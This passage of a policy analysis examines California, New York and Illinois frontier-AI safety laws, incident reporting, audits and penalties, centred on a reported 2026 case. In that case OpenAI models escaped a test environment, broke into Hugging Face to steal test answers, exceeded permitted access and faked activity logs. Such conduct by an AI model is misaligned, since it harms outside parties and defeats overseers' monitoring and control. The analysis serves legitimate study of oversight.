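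Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to settle. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its internal safety group. The same system card reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours, which points toward autonomy. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of complex, multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model rarely acted covertly but was very good at sabotage when instructed to do it.

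A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule for resolving unclear wording in a company's own promises. It would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time, as the Midas Project assumed. If it was, and the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI's good faith would not excuse the breach. OpenAI's note raises another problem, because the 30-day rule applies to material changes but not to clarifications. A company that can call a change a clarification can avoid having to justify it.

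The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty is known to have followed.

The argument returned in a more serious form in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer use a lack of autonomy as its reason for leaving out the protections.

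He and others also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has worked out suitable safeguards. Johnston conceded that the definition of Critical was open to dispute, since one version requires a model to find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels." By then OpenAI had named its Frontier Governance Framework as the document it uses to comply with SB 53, and Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. The promise to halt is therefore enforceable in California only to the extent that the newer framework repeats it.

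OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Some training of Astra continued under stricter security. It is unclear whether this satisfied the pledge to halt, because the 2025 framework never defined a Critical standard of safeguards. The slowdown is evidence against the view that companies always drop their commitments when they become burdensome. But the company's stated reasons for it were the Hugging Face incident and the new evidence about Astra, not state law.

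### Weak promises and the case for disclosure

Johnston called SB 53 a very low bar because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it. Gallagher argued that companies that write their own rules will end up with the weakest ones. Outside audits alone would not solve this, since a company audited against an undemanding framework will usually pass.

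Legal enforcement gives companies a reason to put their precise commitments somewhere other than the safety frameworks the law requires. Before 2026, a company that broke a specific promise risked little more than embarrassment. Now breaking one made in such a framework can lead to a lawsuit, so vague promises are much safer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep a separate voluntary policy. Their motives may have been innocent, but every company that writes a framework from now on will have the same incentive.

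The argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows the right rules. Dean Ball, who favors regulating companies instead of models, says SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define best practices. A detailed safety standard from early 2025 might have included little about models breaking out of their test environments. Disclosure also lets outsiders find problems. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a candid system card.

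That last point is a weaker defense of the law than it looks, because OpenAI published both kinds of document before SB 53 required them. California added a duty to publish for less willing companies, a ban on misleading statements and the threat of a lawsuit. No lawsuit is known to have been filed yet, so it is too early to say how much the threat changes what companies do. If the attorney general never acts on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, companies will have little reason to take the threat seriously.

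Disclosure is a reasonable place to start, but SB 53 requires too little precision. Legislators could fix much of this without setting a safety level themselves. They removed the phrase "in specific detail" from the 2025 bill, which would have let companies choose their own testing procedures but required them to describe those procedures clearly enough for others to tell when they had not followed them. A similar requirement for thresholds and mitigations would reduce disputes over wording. Companies could still make weak promises, which only a standard set by someone else could prevent, but the weakness would be easy to see.

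## Incident reports and whistleblower protection

Frameworks and transparency reports describe what a developer plans and expects. Frontier developers must also report incidents to the state, but only those that fit a narrow definition. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### Four kinds of incident

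All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, it is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

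Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Companies have to report theft of model weights or loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. For example, a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of its best model if no one was killed or injured as a result.

Property damage alone can count as a materialized catastrophe, but the harm apparently has to exceed one of the thresholds for catastrophic risk, either 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

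Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. Instead, the developer has to judge whether its model was deceptive and whether the behavior shows an increased risk of catastrophe, and both are hard to establish.

The bill's author described the duty more broadly in 2025. A press release on the California State Senate's website gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies would have to report, without mentioning injuries.

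### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
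| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The deadlines also start at different points. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois counts from the moment the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a company has strong evidence of an incident on March 3 and confirms it on March 10, Illinois requires a report by March 6, but the company could argue that California gives it until March 25.

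New York's law has both starting points, a reasonable belief "or" a determination that an incident has occurred. A company might claim the later date, March 13, but that would make the reasonable-belief clause nearly pointless.

The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that handles AI.

An ordinary report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief, plain description. The states' reporting forms must also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. No state requires developers to explain what caused an incident or how they responded. Members of the public can file reports too, but officials don't have to review them.

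Reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states, and Cal OES invites developers on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to submit them confidentially. The public will learn about the reports mainly through the yearly summaries, which combine incidents and leave out names.

Officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government. New York's office may also share companies' summaries of risk from internal use, but officials in California and Illinois have no similar permission. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary first published by Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that the federal government may need these summaries, since the most capable models are often unreleased.

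### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use.

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, played a smaller part. The models obtained limited private data and login credentials from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. About 700 agents, or separate running copies of the models, took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

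Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day the company linked the attack to its own models. On July 21 it notified Hugging Face and published an initial description of the attack. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also gotten into four accounts on other online services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners.

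The full technical report came on August 26. OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed unauthorized internet access and messages between agents in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published their own report the same day. At OpenAI's request, they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also limited their review to 18 days of activity starting on June 26, which excluded the events of May.

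Nobody has publicly confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report with California, and such a report would be confidential.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Of the three laws, only California's was in force. Its duty to report also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it did not matter that the main model was unreleased. For the duty to apply, the model must have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the figure, but a model of that scale very likely exceeds the threshold.

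Theft of weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone is injured. Nobody was hurt here, so neither category applies, even though "loss of control" is a fair description of what happened.

**Catastrophic harm.** The models' conduct closely matches two kinds the statute lists, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control, but the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

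**Deception.** This is the only real possibility, and it has several requirements:

- *Deceptive techniques.* Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later report found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.
- *Subverting controls or monitoring.* The models clearly got past OpenAI's controls, but the statute requires them to have used deception to do so. Most of the breakout was ordinary hacking. The faked logs would qualify if their purpose was to mislead OpenAI's monitoring.
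- *No evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.* The test measured hacking skill, not deception, so this exception probably does not apply. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, but the exception is narrower than that.
- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet, since an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is far removed from a catastrophe. But the clause is about risk, not damage, and OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented" and a "warning shot." The difficulty is that the statute has no baseline for "increased," and skill at hacking does not by itself make 50 deaths foreseeable.

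Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold." METR's findings about the logs came out more than two weeks later. They support a reasonable case that OpenAI should have reported the incident as deception, though a court could easily disagree. A cautious company would have filed a report anyway, since the report needed to be only a few sentences long.

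OpenAI went public two days after the July 19 alarm, and a 15-day deadline would have run until August 3, so the deadline was not the problem. The late-May warning signs are more troubling. If California had required OpenAI to report them, the report would have been due by mid-June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But under the current definition, those signs are even harder to classify as a critical safety incident than the attack itself.

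Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta also disclosed breakouts. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

These were all voluntary disclosures, and companies do not always make them. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and said the company had not answered detailed questions about other attacks.

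### Proposals to widen reporting

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents," meaning conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

The request, as Engadget quotes it, would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it is for monitoring and does not mention reporting. It also defines serious incidents by the danger to third parties, so a model that took over its own developer's research cluster might not count as one.

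Mandatory monitoring would still fix a weakness in the reporting rules. Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on the evaluations in question. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

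In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents," according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. On November 18, his panel of four experts recommended that companies report more kinds of incidents, and within 48 hours instead of 15 days, CalMatters reported. The panel also made broader proposals, such as emergency shutdown powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7.

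Of the panel's two changes to reporting, the broader definition matters much more than the 48-hour deadline. The deadline would have made no difference in July because, in the state's view, there was nothing to report.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safeguards. They want state agencies to be able to refine this list by regulation and to investigate, since a date and a short description would leave most of the important questions about the Hugging Face incident unanswered. Officials would want to know, for example, how hard the test environment was to escape and whether there had been earlier warnings.

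They are less concerned about speed. They think many incidents do not need an urgent report, and that a company's staff should spend the first days containing the problem. Where fast reporting would interfere with that, the company could send a simple notice first and a detailed report later. This would be compatible with the panel's 48-hour deadline, as long as the first notice stays short.

A broad definition could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, because AI models often cheat on tests and few cases are worth an official's time. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less serious events into periodic reports, which seems sensible for minor cheating. Even a much broader law could still require a separate report each time a model breaks into another company's systems.

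### Who can blow the whistle

Employees can alert the authorities even when their company has no duty to report, or has decided that it has none. SB 53 protects them from retaliation, but most of its protections apply only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but excludes a salesperson who overhears something alarming, as well as contractors and former employees.

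A covered employee may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

Protecting reports of danger matters because SB 53 sets no safety level, so a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. An employee also doesn't have to wait until someone gets hurt before reporting a danger. A safety researcher at OpenAI who saw the warning signs in late May and feared a catastrophe might have been legally protected in going to the attorney general, even if the company had nothing to report.

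The list of recipients does not include journalists or, oddly, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Employees outside the covered group can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law.

Companies may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, and must tell them their rights. Large frontier developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report monthly on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

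An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof favors the employee. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher three weeks after she contacts the attorney general. She must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her attorney's fees.

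### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied the definition of a covered employee, the notices and the internal channel. These duties start on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Covered employees in Illinois can also report directly to the state's emergency management agency.

But the Illinois act has none of California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary relief or attorney's fees, and it does not create a right to sue. Employees will probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which legislators amended in the same bill. The amendment protects any employee, not just safety staff, who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. It does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might cover a tip to a journalist. The Whistleblower Act also protects employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to the public.

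Illinois legislators seem to have made a drafting error as well. They exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption covers reports made under section 30 of the act, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as intended, but an employee worried about exposure might not want to rely on that.

New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's text is about employees. The law firm Davis Polk lists the omission among the notable differences from California's law. The act does not limit rights under other laws, so employees in New York still have whatever protection the state's general whistleblower law gives them.

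California's expert panel recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would help outside specialists who test models and people who resign before speaking out, as an Anthropic researcher did in September. A company can't fire someone who has already left, but it could still threaten to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

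## Audits, regulators and penalties

Under SB 53, developers check their own compliance. California learns that a company has broken its framework only if the company admits it, an employee reports it or an outsider notices. Illinois will add a yearly outside audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' alert *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

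### The Illinois audit

The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company must then hire an auditor every year, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029.

The Illinois General Assembly did not create a license for auditors, and no state office approves them. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who know the technical side of frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had worked with a few AI safety researchers could probably qualify.

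Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models, so an auditor who wants to rerun a safety test may have to argue that a model counts as "materials."

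The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor's signature

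Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions." This may be a drafting mistake, because another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. The attorney general could probably still get the full report in a lawsuit.

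### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which sets out developers' duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and bans misleading statements. Section 10 also requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the auditor has to check that too. The audit does not directly cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections.

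The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A model scores 78 percent, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor should find that the company complied, even if she thinks 80 percent is far too high. The act calls for recommendations on how to comply, not on where to set the threshold.

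The ban on misleading statements is a partial exception. If a company announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, an auditor can hardly tell whether the statement is materially false without judging the risk herself. She may avoid the question in practice, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

An unfavorable audit carries no fine, but the attorney general can use it as evidence in a lawsuit against a developer for violating its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had to rely on what OpenAI had published. An auditor could have read the internal records of the release decision and checked whether OpenAI's staff had understood the safeguards rule the way the company later explained it.

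### Are audits too subjective?

TechNet complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments because no national standards or certifications existed. This is partly right. Generally accepted auditing standards come from financial auditing and cover things like how to gather evidence and document conclusions. But a financial auditor also has detailed accounting rules to compare a company's books against, whereas an auditor in Illinois will have the developer's own framework instead.

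An audit therefore needs more or less judgment depending on how the developer wrote its framework. An auditor can check from the dates whether a company published its transparency report on time. She could also have checked fairly easily whether xAI met its numerical limit on lying. OpenAI's safeguards rule would have been much harder to check, because she would have had to choose between two readings of it. Auditors also need judgment to apply the words "substantially" and "material", although financial auditors routinely decide which errors are material.

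Precise frameworks would remove much of the subjectivity, but developers have a reason to keep them vague. Michigan's pending bill, HB 4668, would sensibly require auditors to report any part of a company's safety protocol too unclear for them to tell whether the company had followed it. An Illinois auditor may point this out but doesn't have to.

### Who pays the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result of an audit, but the developer can take that result into account when deciding whether to hire the auditor again the next year. A small audit firm with three large clients might lose a third of its revenue by upsetting one of them.

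Illinois does not limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer or require developers to change auditors periodically. It also doesn't explicitly bar auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit. A large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest," but the act doesn't define the term.

There is good evidence from another field that these arrangements matter. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment tested these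 three changes together, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging compliance with a safety framework. Still, Illinois has not adopted any of the three changes.

The Illinois audit is still an improvement on voluntary reviews. OpenAI limited the scope of one such review, METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident. A developer can't narrow an Illinois audit this way, because the act defines what the auditor must cover and gives them a right to the materials they need.

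### Other audit proposals

California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing SB 53. Michigan's HB 4668 is close to the Illinois model, with a yearly audit of whether a company has followed its own protocol.

Two other bills from California's 2025–26 session are about the auditors. SB 813 is based on independent verification organizations, private bodies that government approves to assess AI systems or developers. An early version would have given developers that sought certification a defense against some lawsuits over harm from their models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

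State approval of auditors would partly answer TechNet's objection, because someone would have checked their qualifications. But it would not remove the financial pressure. If developers can choose among several approved auditors, those auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient, unless the state withdraws approval from the ones that do.

Illinois lets a developer comply with a future federal standard instead of the state act only if that standard also requires independent audits.

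### Who enforces the laws

In all three states, the attorney general brings the lawsuits when developers violate their frameworks or fail to file reports. The agencies that receive the reports have different powers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| General power to write rules | No clear power | Yes | None in the act |
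| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

New York's choice of agency may matter because the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, is used to examining companies and asking for more when their answers are inadequate. The agencies in California and Illinois mainly deal with emergencies such as fires and floods. The department's rules could specify, for example, what a summary of internal risk must contain.

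In Illinois, a large developer must also pay a fee when it files the disclosure statement required to operate there. This resembles a license, but the act doesn't let the agency reject a company because its models are dangerous, and the statement doesn't cover safety.

If a company doesn't file, the agency can hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. It can also collect any unpaid fees. The act doesn't authorize the agency to shut the company's models down.

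The fee is the company's share of the state's cost of administering the act. If that came to $3 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $300,000. The Illinois General Assembly did not specify whether companies pay equally or according to size. Either way, developers rather than taxpayers pay for the supervision, which makes it easier for the agency to hire people who understand the technology.

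Illinois also bars its cities from regulating frontier models. Private citizens can't sue under the act. As in California, the main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks Illinois law but faces no fine under it.

### How large the penalties are

The maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million are 0.2 percent and 0.6 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

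Earlier proposals had much larger fines. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 tied its largest penalties to the cost of the computing used to train the model, at 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent after that. The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

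State fines could be large, depending on how courts count violations. Suppose a company runs a model for 100 days without a safeguard it promised in its framework. If that is one violation, the maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million. If each day is a separate violation, the maximum is $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 99, or $298 million in total. The Illinois General Assembly left open which way to count.

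On the lower count, the fine alone would not deter a company that cared only about money, because delaying an important release by a few weeks could easily cost more than $3 million. But in a lawsuit, the attorney general can also demand internal documents, a finding that the company misled the public can damage its reputation with customers and investors, and other people may use the same evidence in their own suits. These consequences probably matter more to a large developer than the fine, but they arise only if the attorney general is willing to sue.

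### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

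The suit makes two claims, which International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out.

1. **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents get into other organizations' systems without permission.

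2. **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing, to businesses, public institutions and internet users, outweighs its social value.

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant indirectly, because a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

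Some of the allegations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. But SB 53 makes a company's policies binding only if they are in its frontier AI framework, and it bans misleading statements only if they are about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. An assurance that a test environment was secure might fall outside that ban. The Unfair Competition Law has neither of these limits.

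It also offers stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides for fines, while Bonta is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also wants the company to repay improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

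That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many violations in a single case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. In OpenAI's case, the count could range from the number of incidents to the number of people who received a misleading statement. At one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents would total only $400,000 for both defendants together.

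OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. The incidents were not necessarily all cyberattacks.

Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The complaint accuses the company of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

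The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own security monitoring raised the alarm, and the company then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters because the state's case depends partly on how poor the monitoring was.

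OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

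Pusateri has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed breakouts too. But the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading depends on what it told the public and what it knew at the time. No court has ruled on either claim.

### Can general law do the job?

The lawsuit is the best test so far of whether states need AI statutes. Bonta argued at his press conference that the ordinary rule for cars and toys also applies here: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." If he wins, California will have used older laws to address an incident that its new AI law did not require OpenAI to report.

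States that have no frontier AI statute can also use general law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The state filed ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case, the Associated Press reports. Pennsylvania joined other states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

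California Attorney General Bonta had already gotten safety commitments from OpenAI without an AI statute. When the company restructured in 2025, his office investigated what would happen to its nonprofit's assets. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a commitment to prioritize safety among the concessions he won. But he had that leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to change its structure, which is not true of most developers.

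Some general laws are hard to apply to AI. The federal law against computer fraud, for example, depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the models to attack Hugging Face. An expert quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said a foreign state that deliberately attacked Hugging Face in this way would probably have violated that law. The claims Bonta chose don't require proof that OpenAI intended the attack.

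A bigger weakness of general law is that developers can learn little from it in advance about what they must do. Terms like "unfair" and "nuisance" do not specify how isolated a test environment must be or how closely a company must watch its agents. A developer may find out only years later, from a judge, that its safeguards were inadequate. For companies that complain about unclear rules, this is worse than SB 53, which at least lists what they have to do. A court order could also interfere with OpenAI's testing far more than any disclosure law does.

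Enforcing general laws also requires information. Much of California's case comes from OpenAI's reports and its admissions to investigators, and Bonta says he still lacks details of many incidents. A state with mandatory incident reports and audits would know earlier what to investigate. Published frameworks also help with deception claims because they put a company's promises on record.

AI statutes sometimes need general law to enforce them. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but has no enforcement clause. The Institute for Law & AI expects the attorney general to use the Unfair Competition Law against companies that don't comply.

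### Private lawsuits and liability

The Unfair Competition Law also lets private parties sue, which SB 53 mostly doesn't. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. The groups want court orders rather than money, but they first have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for advocacy organizations.

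People injured by a model can also sue for damages under ordinary negligence law. In principle, this gives developers a reason to be careful without a regulator deciding what careful means. It works less well for catastrophes. If a model causes $10 billion in damage and its developer has only $4 billion in assets, the developer can't pay the other $6 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the harm.

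Insurance might fill the gap, but perhaps not for the worst cases. The Platkin LLP complaint quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic, preparing to go public, warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have weakened liability further. It would have shielded developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published their safety protocols and transparency reports. A developer that met this condition could have avoided paying victims of harm caused by its carelessness. Under SB 315, the rival bill that became law, complying with the act does not excuse a developer from its duties under any other law.

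## Proposals to restrict training and release

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not let the state stop a company from training or releasing a model because it is too dangerous. Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill with a rule against unsafe releases, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill and New York's governor had that state's bill rewritten. In November 2026 Newsom published a plan that is stricter than either bill.

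### SB 1047

SB 53 has no duties that a company must meet before it starts training a model. SB 1047 had several. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill's formal name, a developer had to do the following before training a covered model:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers
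- build the ability to shut it down promptly
- write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it

A good reason to start this early is that someone can steal a model, or the model can attack other computers, long before its release. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

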